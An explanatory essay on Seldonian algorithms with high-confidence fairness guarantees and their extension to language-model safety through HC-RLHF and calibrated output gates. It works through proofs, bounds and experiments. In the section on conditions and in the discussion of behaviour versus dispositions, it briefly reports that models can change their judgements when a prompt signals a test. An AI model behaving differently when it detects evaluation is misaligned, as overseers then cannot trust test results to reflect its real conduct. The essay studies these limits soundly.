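# What guaranteed-fairness algorithms reveal about guaranteeing alignment properties

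## What a fairness guarantee promises

A fairness guarantee is a proved statement that, under certain assumptions, a machine-learning algorithm has at most a small probability of returning a model that breaks a set limit on unfair treatment. The user of the algorithm chooses both the limit, such as the largest acceptable gap between the shares of men and women who get a loan, and the probability, such as 5 per cent. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) set out a general framework for such algorithms, and *Science* published a later version as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). Thomas and his colleagues named the algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

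The framework has applied to more than fairness from the start. Its first examples included insulin dosing, and Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. That work is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. How useful the method is there depends on what the guarantee covers, which is narrower than the word "guarantee" suggests.

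### Classifiers, populations and samples

A classifier is a rule that predicts an unknown outcome from known facts. A bank's classifier might use an applicant's income and credit history (X) to predict whether the applicant will repay (Y).

To measure how good such a rule is, statisticians treat the population as a probability distribution. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, compares a distribution to a fixed table. Each row describes one combination of characteristics and has a weight for how common it is. Sampling means picking rows at random in proportion to their weights. Draws are independent if the result of one doesn't affect the others, and statisticians usually assume that every example in a dataset is drawn independently from the same table.

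Real populations change over time, and a prediction can alter the outcome it concerns, but the table accounts for neither possibility. For example, a school may flag a student as likely to drop out and then provide help that leads the student to stay.

### Three ways to compare groups

Most fairness research compares averages across groups of people, and three comparisons come up constantly.

- Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity or statistical parity, require the classifier to approve each group equally often. If 70 per cent of the men who apply for a mortgage get one, so do 70 per cent of the women.
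- Equal error rates, or equalised odds, require mistakes to be equally common in each group. Among job applicants who would do well, an employer wrongly rejects the same share of men and women, and among those who would do badly it wrongly accepts the same share.
- Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. Of the borrowers with a 40 per cent risk score, 40 per cent of the men default and 40 per cent of the women do.

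Each measure leaves something out. A lender can equalise selection rates by approving qualified people in one group and random people in the other, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. Equalised odds, introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), prevents this by taking account of who would repay. A weaker version in the same paper, equal opportunity, compares only the people with the favourable outcome, such as those who would repay. The measures also conflict with one another in most realistic cases, so a user has to choose between them.

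### The formula

The guarantee itself is one line:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the dataset, which is random because another draw from the same population would have produced different people. The algorithm, a, takes a dataset and returns a model, so a(D) is the model trained on D. The behavioural constraint, g, assigns each model a number that is above zero exactly when the model behaves in the way the user has ruled out. The failure probability, δ, is the largest chance of a bad result that the user will accept. Pr stands for probability. The line means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a model that satisfies the constraint.

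Thomas and colleagues tried this on records of 43,303 students, using entrance exam scores to predict their grades in the first three semesters of university. They calculated each model's average prediction error for men and for women, and set g to the size of the difference minus a tolerance of 0.05 grade points. On average, three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the research group's own plain-language account, gives the difference as about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept it within 0.05. Their 95 per cent confidence level was approximate, because they used a statistical bound that is exact only for normally distributed averages.

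The user can choose a different g. In a related experiment, the user could type in a rule, such as one allowing the false negative rates of men and women to differ by at most 0.1. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses a more demanding constraint. Its model produces a summary of each person for other people's classifiers to use, and g is the largest gap in selection rates that any classifier using these summaries could produce, minus the tolerance.

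### What the probability refers to

The 95 per cent in the formula describes the algorithm. If we repeatedly drew a new dataset from the same population and ran the algorithm on each one, in the long run at most 5 runs in 100 would end with a model that breaks the limit. The 95 per cent is not the chance that a particular finished model is fair. That model either breaks the limit or does not, so, as Thomas and colleagues point out, the probability that it is safe is zero or one.

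The difference matters in practice because a Seldonian algorithm may return no model. It trains a candidate on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test does not show that the candidate meets the constraint, the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), which Chittepu and colleagues count as safe by setting g(NSF) = 0. Suppose that every model the algorithm could train breaks the limit. With δ at 5 per cent, the guarantee still holds if the algorithm returns NSF in 95 runs out of 100 and an unfair model in the other five, even though every model it returns is unfair.

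Thomas and colleagues rejected the option of attaching the confidence to each model separately and picking the best one that looks safe. Among many candidates, some unsafe ones will look safe by luck, and a search for the best performer may well land on one of those. The chance of ending up with an unsafe model can be as high as δ multiplied by the number of candidates. With δ at 5 per cent and twenty candidates, that limit is 100 per cent, which gives no protection.

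### An average over a population

The failure probability also doesn't measure how many people get a bad decision. That depends on g, which is built from averages in the usual constraints. In the student grades example, a model that overrates half the women by a full grade point and underrates the other half by the same amount has an average error of zero for women. If its average error for men is also zero, it passes, even though every prediction for a woman is badly wrong.

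Averages can also hide worse outcomes for whole groups. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) constructs an example in which men and women receive favourable decisions at the same 50 per cent rate, as do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. But lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women receive them less often than everyone else. A model that made these decisions would satisfy a guarantee that covers gender and skin tone separately.

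A classifier that makes mistakes cannot be fair to every possible subgroup. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) shows that it will be unfair to the subgroup made up of the people it gets wrong. Fairness to each individual requires treating similar people similarly, and Buyl and De Bie argue that an unbiased test of who is similar would be as hard to build as a fair classifier. So somebody has to decide which groups the constraint names, and the guarantee holds for those groups on average.

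### Penalties during training

A more common approach is to penalise unfairness while the model learns. The training procedure minimises prediction error plus λ times a measure of unfairness, where λ sets how much fairness counts. This often reduces unfairness, but it does not guarantee that the finished model's unfairness will stay within a limit the user sets.

Part of the trouble is that λ is hard to choose. Thomas and colleagues simulated a hiring problem with 1,000 past applicants, in which ordinary linear regression favoured one group by 0.67 on an aptitude scale running roughly from −3 to 3. A λ of about 4.9 reduced the average gap to 0.1, but half that value left it well above that. They could find the right setting only because they had simulated the population and could keep drawing new datasets from it. A tolerance is easier to choose because it is in the same units as the gap.

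A model with a small fairness gap on its training data may also have a larger one on new data. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared three penalty methods with ordinary training on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending. Under all four methods, fairness on the training data poorly predicted fairness on unseen people, particularly when data were scarce. Some penalties doubled the difference between the two relative to ordinary training. A penalised model can still be the fairer one on new cases, but the unfairness measured in training is not evidence that a model meets the limit, so a Seldonian algorithm checks the limit on data it has held back.

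### Language models and agents

A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers to instructions. In the next stage, as Chittepu and colleagues describe it, people choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, while keeping it close to its earlier version. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools. In each round it receives context, such as a request or the result of its last step, and selects an action.

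The same formula applies here unchanged. Chittepu and colleagues let a(D) be a language model and g be the average harmfulness of its responses minus a tolerance τ. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related limit for agents, a cap on the expected harm of an action. In its medical example, the harm is false claims in an answer. Both limits apply to averages, as in the fairness work.

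### Bounds on behaviour and claims about dispositions

People use "alignment guarantee" for two different claims. One is a behavioural bound, which limits how often a stated behaviour can occur across a stated population of cases. The other is a dispositional claim about what the model is inclined to do in all situations, including untested ones.

Random testing can support a bound on the share of behavioural checks a model would violate. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes a procedure in which the tester draws checks at random, runs the model on fresh examples for each, and accepts it only if it passes them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, either the model fails one of the drawn checks or the share of all checks that it would violate by more than a set margin is at most ε. An accepted model may still violate some checks, and because the amount of testing grows in proportion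 to 1/ε, no finite amount brings the bound to zero.

Passing tests cannot establish a claim about a model's dispositions in the same way. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers two models that have different dispositions but the same probability of producing any given test record. No rule based only on the records can tell them apart. A passed test therefore identifies only a set of models that would have done equally well, and some of them may behave differently outside the test. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Aristotle's account of character, and sensibly adds that a good inner disposition would not excuse a system that keeps causing harm.

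Agarwal (2026) goes further in *No Certificate for Alignment* and argues that nobody can formally certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. In one example, a model receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above a threshold. The model counts as aligned if it says "yes" to at least 95 per cent of inputs. A model with a threshold of 0.04 passes and one with a threshold of 0.06 fails. The two models differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester whose inputs all fall outside that range cannot tell them apart.

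The argument is sound, but it concerns a verifier that must never certify a bad model, whereas a fairness guarantee permits errors with probability δ. If the tester draws 150 inputs uniformly at random, the probability that at least one comes from the strip is just over 95 per cent, and one is enough to tell the two models apart. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which is pessimistic about certification in general, also accepts that some restricted properties may be practical to verify.

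A fairness guarantee bounds a system's behaviour but does not cover its dispositions. This matters little for a loan classifier, which receives a few facts about an applicant and nothing about the circumstances in which it is being used. A language model reads everything in its context, which may include signs of where it is being used and who is asking, so its good behaviour in one setting is weaker evidence of how it will behave in another.

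### The conditions

The formula protects the user only under certain conditions. If one fails, the chance of returning a bad model may exceed δ, or the model may satisfy a limit other than the one the user wanted.

1. The user can express the unwanted behaviour as a constraint, and at least one useful model can satisfy all the constraints together.
2. The data measure what the user cares about. Buyl and De Bie give the example of arrests, which are a poor record of crimes where police watch one group more closely. For language models the worry is the cost model, a model trained on human judgements to score how harmful a response is.
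3. The test data played no part in choosing the candidate, and the upper confidence bound, the figure that should lie above the true value of g with the stated probability, is valid for those data. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* identifies learned evaluators as a source of hidden dependence that can break this condition while the system still appears certified.
4. There are enough data on every group and every kind of failure that the constraint covers. Without them a sound algorithm will usually answer NSF.
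5. The test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet in use.
6. Using the model does not change the population, and the model operates in the same arrangement of people and software as in the test.
7. The model treats a test case and a real case alike. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that a single sentence signalling a test can change models' judgements about starting a war.

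## How a guaranteed-fairness algorithm works

A Seldonian algorithm can use any technique, even an unreliable one, to search for a candidate, because its guarantee comes entirely from checking that candidate on held-back data.

### From data to decision

The regression algorithm in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* takes four steps.

1. It splits the data, keeping 20 per cent for choosing a model and 80 per cent for testing it.
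2. In candidate selection, it trains a single model, the candidate, on the first part.
3. In the safety test, it runs the candidate on the second part and calculates an upper confidence bound on g.
4. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns NSF.

Using more of the data for the search usually produces a better candidate, but it leaves less for the test, which loosens the bound and makes a good candidate more likely to fail.

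An accurate candidate is useless if it fails the test, so the search can look for the most accurate model that seems likely to pass. Because the designer knows the form of the test, the search can predict the result by calculating the same kind of bound on its own data. This prediction tends to be too optimistic because the search compares many models on the same records. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, compensate by doubling the margin of error during the search.

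The test needs numbers that it can average. To measure the gap in prediction error between men and women, the algorithm pairs women with men in the test data and subtracts one error from the other, which gives one estimate of the gap per pair. Since the gap could be too large in either direction, the algorithm calculates two bounds and assigns half of δ to each.

Some constraints are ratios rather than averages. For example, the 80 per cent rule, which comes from US employment practice, requires one group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the other's. To check this, the algorithm estimates a range for each group's rate and calculates the most extreme ratio those ranges allow. If the women's rate is between 40 and 50 per cent and the men's is between 50 and 60 per cent, the women's rate could be as low as two-thirds of the men's, so the candidate model fails.

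### Why the guarantee depends only on the test

The proof is short. Let U be the upper confidence bound that the safety test produces.

1. Take any model that someone fixes before drawing the test data. By the definition of an upper confidence bound, the probability that U falls below the model's true g is at most δ.
2. The candidate depends only on the first part of the data. The examples are independent, so the second part carries no information about how the search arrived at the candidate. As far as the test is concerned, the candidate is a model fixed in advance, and step 1 applies to it.
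3. The algorithm returns a bad model only when the candidate's g is above zero and U is zero or less. In that case U is below g, and the probability of that is at most δ.
4. In every other case the algorithm returns a model within the limit or returns NSF, which counts as within the limit. So Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

These steps do not depend on how the search works. A poor search makes NSF more common, but it cannot push the chance of returning a bad model above δ. This removes much of the risk from the penalty methods described earlier, where a badly chosen λ leaves too large a gap. In the student grades experiment, a penalty with λ = 0.1 left a gap of 0.26 grade points between men and women, more than five times the limit. With the same penalty inside a Seldonian algorithm, the gap was 0.03.

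### One safety test in numbers

Suppose a model is allowed to fail in at most 10 per cent of cases, so that g is its failure rate minus 0.10. It fails in 80 of 1,000 held-out cases. The observed rate of 8 per cent is within the limit, but the true rate could be higher, and the test has to allow for that.

Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin that depends on the number of cases, on δ and on the range of possible scores. Each case here scores 0 or 1, so the range is 1. With δ at 0.05, the upper bound on the failure rate is

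0.08 + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.119

or about 11.9 per cent. That is above 10 per cent, and the algorithm returns NSF.

Student's t-test also takes account of how much the scores vary. Their standard deviation is about 0.271, and the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence with 1,000 cases is about 1.646. The bound becomes

0.08 + 1.646 × 0.271 / √1,000 ≈ 0.094

or about 9.4 per cent, and the same model passes on the same data.

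Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the cases are independent and the scores stay within a known range. It doesn't account for how much the scores vary, so it has to allow for the most variable case, a model that fails half the time. The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem, this becomes nearly true as samples grow, but it is rarely exactly true.

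*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* calls an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions of this kind. The "quasi" means that the chance of returning a bad model is only approximately δ or less. Designers should state their assumptions. They should not label a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it applies only to normally distributed averages, when the averages in practice will be only roughly normal.

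The approximation can fail badly when failures are rare and the sample is small. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent, the model's true failure rate is 2 per cent, and there are 50 test cases. The sample will contain no failures about 36 per cent of the time. Its mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-test's bound is also zero and the model passes. The user asked for an error probability of 5 per cent, but the actual probability is about 36 per cent.

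But the stricter bound can need far more data. In the simulated hiring problem from the previous section, with a tolerance of 0.1, the version using Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 past applicants before it returned a model more than half the time. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and its rate of bad models still stayed below 5 per cent. UMass's tutorial on building these algorithms focuses on the quasi-Seldonian kind for this reason.

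A user can avoid the choice when the measure is a simple count of failures. In the worked example, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which describes counts of independent yes-or-no events, gives an upper bound of about 9.6 per cent, so the model passes without any assumption of normality. The same calculation doesn't work for grade errors, which can take many values.

### Predicting students' grades

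The student grades experiment used the t-test version. The researchers predicted each student's grades with a model trained on all the others. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept the gap between men and women to at most 0.03 grade points, within the limit of 0.05. The fairer models were slightly less accurate overall. A penalty with λ at 1 also reduced the average gap to 0.04, but its results varied enough that it would probably break the limit more than 5 per cent of the time.

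This is weaker evidence for the guarantee than it seems from the number of students. Any two of the 43,303 training sets differ by a single student, so the runs are close to a single run on one dataset, while the guarantee is about many datasets.

A second experiment in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* tests that more directly. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0. The researchers used a range of training set sizes, drew 250 random training sets of each size, and checked the resulting models on other students. They repeated this for five definitions of fairness, including equal selection rates and equal error rates. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the fairness limit less than 5 per cent of the time in every setting.

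Two other fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, did not. Part of that comparison puts them at a disadvantage because it includes definitions they were not built to enforce, but on small training sets they often returned unfair models even under their own definitions. The Seldonian algorithms' reliability came with lower accuracy in some settings and frequent "No Solution Found" (NSF) results when there was little data.

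### Simulated insulin doses

The insulin experiment applied the framework to a series of decisions. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to keep their blood sugar from rising too high, but too much insulin can make it dangerously low. A common formula calculates the dose from current blood sugar, meal size, and two settings that differ from person to person. The algorithm looked for better settings using records of previous days.

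The researchers used a simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal trials. The simulated patient ate three meals a day of random size at random times. Both algorithms they compared tried to keep blood sugar near a target, and both penalized low readings twice as heavily as high ones. The Seldonian algorithm also had a constraint that the new settings must not increase low blood sugar compared with the current ones.

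Over 200 trials, the standard algorithm often chose settings that increased low blood sugar, even though its score penalised this, while the Seldonian algorithm never did. If the Seldonian algorithm's true failure rate were 1.5 per cent, 200 trials without a failure would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so the rate for this patient was probably lower. The algorithm began to improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data, whereas Thomas and colleagues had reported three to six months in their preprint.

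All the data come from one person, so the constraint's guarantee applies to that person. Medical studies, by contrast, often show that a treatment is better on average across a group, and some patients may still do worse. The guarantee still depends on the simulator, and the researchers did not propose the algorithm for clinical use.

### Tutoring, loans and reoffending

For many decisions, the data show only the outcome of the action taken. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm that Blossom Metevier and colleagues published in 2019, works with such data. It estimates how a new decision rule would perform by giving more weight to past cases in which the old rule took an action that the new one favours.

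In the tutoring experiment, the researchers invented an arithmetic operation, taught it to 1,403 women and 1,178 men through different tutorials, and gave everyone ten questions. One tutorial explained the operation correctly to men and incorrectly to women. In one version, the researchers reweighted the data so that men made up 80 per cent of the learners. This version is a good test of whether a constraint protects a minority, because a rule that maximises the average score could do well by choosing the tutorial that misleads women.

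In the loan experiment, RobinHood kept its failure rate acceptable over 50 trials with training sets of up to about 400 applicants. With more data, its performance approached that of methods without a safety test. However, the fairness limit was loose, allowing approval rates for men and women to differ by up to 23 percentage points. The competing methods soon met it too, so it is hard to tell from this experiment how much the safety test adds. In the third experiment, the algorithms predicted whether offenders would commit another crime, with a constraint that compared racial groups.

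The published NeurIPS reviews of the RobinHood paper, *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), are favourable but raise useful doubts. One reviewer objected to calling the returned models "fair", since fairness also depends on how people build a model and where they use it. Another noticed that the competing algorithms' failure rates fell towards RobinHood's as the training data grew. This fits the student-grade results, where the other fairness methods had the most trouble with small training sets.

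*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) points out that RobinHood's search method is also hard to apply to large datasets with many variables. The method tries candidate rules and compares their scores, without using information about which way to adjust each parameter. The proof does not depend on the search method, so a designer can replace that method. Luo and colleagues instead used gradient-based optimisation, the standard way to train neural networks. The software that Hoag, Kostas and colleagues describe in *Seldonian Toolkit* accepts deep neural networks as well as simple regressions. Other researchers have changed the test to cover populations that differ from the training data (Shifty) or the delayed effects of decisions (ELF).

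### Trying again after a failure

The proof covers one candidate and one test, but a team that gets NSF will want to adjust its model and try again.

Suppose a team trains twenty models, all just over the limit, and gives each an independent test with δ at 0.05. If each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by mistake, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Luo and colleagues' algorithm therefore stops after a failed test and does not look for a second candidate.

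Retries are easy to overlook. Running the algorithm again with a different random split is a retry, and so is loosening the tolerance after seeing the result. Developers also retry when they run the same safety evaluation on successive versions of a language model until one passes, even if no one counts the attempts.

Reusing the same test data can make things worse. If the team looks at which cases a model failed, it can adjust the next model to handle those cases. The new candidate then depends on the test data, so step 2 of the proof no longer holds and the 5 per cent figure does not apply even to a single test. Fresh test data fix this problem by making each new test valid again.

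Using fresh data for each attempt does not lower the 64 per cent, because that figure already assumes twenty independent tests. To lower it, the team has to divide its error budget among the attempts. If it plans up to twenty attempts and sets δ at 0.25 per cent for each, the chance that any bad model passes is at most 5 per cent, the sum of the individual limits.

The smaller δ makes every test harder to pass. In the worked example, the t-test's upper bound rises from 9.4 to about 10.4 per cent, so a model that passed as the only candidate now fails. More data can make up for this. With Hoeffding's inequality, cutting δ from 5 per cent to one-twentieth of that, 0.25 per cent, takes exactly twice as many test cases to keep the same margin.

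A team can use one dataset for several tests if it lists its models before looking at the test data and divides δ among them. The insulin algorithm does this without splitting the data. It tests every option on a short list against all the records, with a share of δ for each, and picks the most promising option that passes. A team can also reuse the data if it learns only that a model failed each time and stops at the first pass. The order in which it tries models then doesn't depend on the test data, so the procedure is equivalent to writing the list in advance.

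The permitted failure probabilities for separate constraints add up in the same way. In the standard formulation each constraint has its own δ, so with ten constraints at 5 per cent each, the algorithm could have up to a 50 per cent chance of returning a model that breaks at least one of them. A user who needs all ten to hold together again has to divide the total failure probability they will accept among the constraints.

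### What No Solution Found leaves in place

The formula counts NSF as a success, so an algorithm that ignored its data and always returned NSF would satisfy every guarantee but be useless.

The researchers accept this, but reply that the designer is also trying to maximise the algorithm's usefulness and should prefer one that returns NSF less often. Luo and colleagues say that an algorithm which always returns NSF is "of no value", and they measure how often theirs returns a model. The guarantee does not cover that rate.

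The reported results are encouraging for simple tasks. In the student grades experiment, the quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a model in every run. Hoag and colleagues predicted simulated house prices under a rule that accuracy should be similar in two postcode areas. Their algorithm began to return models at about 1,000 data points and never broke the rule, while ordinary regression always did. Both tasks involved only two groups and fairly simple models.

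A user who gets NSF can't tell from that alone whether there was too little data, the search missed a good model, or the constraints are impossible to satisfy together. Metevier and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the probability that RobinHood returns a model approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. One assumption, which a NeurIPS reviewer called very strong, is that a model comfortably within the limit exists. A user who keeps adding data and keeps getting NSF therefore has some reason to suspect, but cannot prove, that the constraints are the problem.

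Another reviewer asked why RobinHood returns NSF instead of a rule that makes decisions at random. Random decisions are not always fair or safe. In the tutoring experiment, they would still give some women the tutorial with the wrong explanation, and a random dose of insulin could be dangerous. A random rule would satisfy some constraints, though. A bank that approved loans by lottery would give men and women the same selection rates and the same error rates, and it would need no data to show this.

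An algorithm could instead return a model unless the data show with high confidence that it breaks the limit. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* mentions this option and rejects it as too weak. In the worked example, such an algorithm would return a model that failed 110 times in 1,000. The observed failure rate is over the limit, but the t-test's lower bound on the true rate is about 9.4 per cent, so the data don't rule out a true rate below the limit.

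The more serious objection is that after the algorithm returns NSF, the existing system usually stays in use, and it may be less fair than the candidate that failed. Suppose a bank's loan officers approve men and women at rates 30 percentage points apart, and the tolerance is 10 points. A candidate with a true gap of 11 points should fail the test, and the bank then continues with its 30-point gap. This counts as a success under the formula, because g(NSF) is set to zero regardless of what the bank does next.

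The insulin experiment avoids this problem by defining g as the increase in low blood sugar compared with the patient's current settings. If the algorithm returns NSF, the patient keeps those settings, so g really is zero. With a fixed limit, such as a 10-point gap, users can find out whether the existing system meets the limit only by measuring that system too. The researchers acknowledge that their framework may not be suitable when there is no existing system and somebody has to make a decision.

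## The same method applied to language models

Researchers can apply the same split, search and test to a language model as to a model that predicts grades. High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (HC-RLHF), published by Chittepu and colleagues in June 2025, is a Seldonian algorithm that does this. Other researchers get statistical guarantees for a language model without training it. Some set a threshold on a finished model's outputs, and others measure how often a fixed model misbehaves on prompts drawn from a stated distribution.

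### Separate scores for help and harm

HC-RLHF builds on the training method introduced in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Ordinary training on human preferences often uses a single reward model, which combines helpfulness and harm into one score without anyone specifying the trade-off between them. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of which answer in each pair is more helpful and which is more harmful. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements.

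In HC-RLHF, the cost model learns only from comparisons. If C(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x, then it predicts that people will call y₁ more harmful than y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)))

If the two scores are equal, people should split evenly. If the first is higher by 2, about 88 per cent should pick it as more harmful.

Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Safe RLHF gives zero a meaning by adding training terms that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. HC-RLHF leaves those terms out, so a user who sets a tolerance of τ = 0 has to read answers with scores near zero to learn how much harm that tolerance allows. The score may also fail to track harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts too strongly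 to trigger words.

Safe RLHF then trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero. It multiplies the cost by a weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the reward. The algorithm adjusts λ during training, using a moving average of recent costs, so the user does not have to guess its value. But it has no final check of whether the trained model's average cost is within the limit.

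### A pessimistic limit during training

HC-RLHF adds that check, and it also trains against a stricter limit:

average cost + K(δ) × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

K(δ) = 4 × t/√B + 2 × t/√n

B is the batch size, the number of answers in one training step, and n is the number of prompts held back for the safety test. Each t is the multiplier from Student's t-test, about 1.3 when δ is 0.1. The first term allows for the noise in an average over one small batch, and the second is twice the margin that the safety test will add. The researchers chose 4 and 2 by experiment.

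They held back 4,000 prompts and trained on four processors with 32 answers each. If that makes B 128, K(δ) is about 0.5. Training then requires the average cost to be about half a standard deviation below the limit, while the safety test requires a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations, so almost all of the pessimism comes from the batch term.

The standard deviation term also makes training penalize the worst answers more heavily. In Safe RLHF, each extra unit of cost carries the same penalty, λ. In the HC-RLHF gradient, the penalty per unit is λ(1 + Kz), where z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's cost exceeds the average. With K at 0.5, this penalty doubles for an answer two standard deviations above the average. The safety test still uses only the average cost.

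### What the theorem needs

In the safety test, the candidate answers each held-back prompt and the cost model scores the answers. The candidate passes if the t-test's upper bound on average cost is at most τ. The published pseudocode compares the bound with zero, which is correct only if τ is zero or the user first subtracts τ from each score.

By the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a model with average cost above τ is at most δ. The proof is the one given earlier for Seldonian algorithms, and it needs three assumptions.

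- The scored answers are independent of one another.
- Their average follows a normal distribution. This is only approximately true, so HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian.
- The prompts in use come from the same distribution as the prompts in the data.

Hoeffding's inequality would remove the need for the second assumption, but it requires scores with a fixed range. A cost model trained on comparisons produces scores without one, so the designer would have to cap them, and the bound would then apply only to the average of the capped scores.

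### What the experiments show

Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee directly with Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three models. They set δ to 0.1 and τ to 0, drew 30 training sets of 1,000 examples each, ran HC-RLHF on each, and measured the results on a large separate dataset. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit.

Thirty trials without a failure are only just enough to support a 10 per cent limit on the probability of failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent trials would be (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 9.5 per cent, so the trials give an upper bound of about 9.5 per cent on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. However, the trials were not fully independent, because the researchers made the training sets by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing repeatedly from one dataset. The results therefore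 show less about how the algorithm would do on fresh data.

Every candidate also passed its safety test. That is a good result for the training method, but it means the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model. Testing candidates just over the limit would show more about whether the test works.

The second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five tolerances, using Llama3.2-3B, 72,000 training examples and one run of each method per tolerance. Both methods met the limit at 0, −4 and −7. At −9 and −12, the two strictest tolerances, only Safe RLHF broke it. One run per tolerance is too few to establish a failure rate, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the pessimistic limit from that of the safety test. With the same test, Safe RLHF would have the same guarantee and would probably have returned NSF at −9 and −12.

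The paper also reports a comparison of the two methods' answers by GPT-4, although its appendix lists the judge as gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model. On 100 unseen prompts, with Llama3.2-3B as the base model, the judge preferred HC-RLHF's answer for helpfulness 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times, with 15 ties. For harmlessness, the count was 46 to 29, with 25 ties. With Qwen2.5-3B, HC-RLHF led 57 to 29 on helpfulness and 49 to 33 on harmlessness. On Safe RLHF's own test prompts, which cover topics such as crime, insults and privacy, more than half of the Llama comparisons were ties, and HC-RLHF won 28 per cent and lost 17 per cent.

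The lead in helpfulness is fairly clear, but the lead in harmlessness is less so, because two equally good methods would still produce a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 about 6 per cent of the time. It is odd that a stricter limit on harm should make answers more helpful, so some of that gain may come from other differences in training, such as the way HC-RLHF compares two answers to the same prompt when it updates the model.

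The same comparisons give a reason to care what happens after NSF. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a user might then go back to the base model. When comparing harmlessness on 100 prompts, the judge preferred HC-RLHF on 85 and the model before preference training on 7. Going back to that earlier model would count as safe under the formula, but users would probably get more harmful answers.

### Leaving the model as it is

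Retraining is expensive, and a company that buys access to someone else's model usually can't do it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) moves Safe RLHF's trade-off from training to the moment when the model answers. The model writes several answers, and the system picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. A higher λ never raises the average cost, so a simple search using a small set of prompts finds a suitable value. When the limit on average cost affects which answers are picked, the ideal λ puts the average cost exactly at the limit, so a small estimation error can push the cost over. The method therefore controls expected cost only approximately, and it lacks HC-RLHF's high-confidence test.

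Other methods for finished models do include such a test. They usually use a gate, which lets an output through only if some score is good enough. The statistical question is how strict to make the gate.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a guarantee in the same form as a Seldonian one. The method uses held-back cases, called calibration data, to choose a setting. With probability at least 1 − δ over draws of the calibration data, the chosen setting has a risk (an average error or harm) of at most α. The procedure has three steps.

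1. List the possible settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, test the hypothesis that its risk is above α.
3. Keep the settings for which the data reject that hypothesis, after correcting for the number of tests. If none remain, return nothing.

The user can then pick any setting that passed, including the one that performs best on the same data. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of settings, just as a team divides it by twenty when it plans twenty attempts at a safety test.

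When the settings have a natural order, the correction for testing many of them can be less conservative. The method in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. It can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

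The settings can also be prompts rather than numbers. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) chooses among prompts for a language model that screens for attacks. It uses one set of examples to write the prompts, a second to bound the share of attacks each prompt misses, and a third only for the final evaluation.

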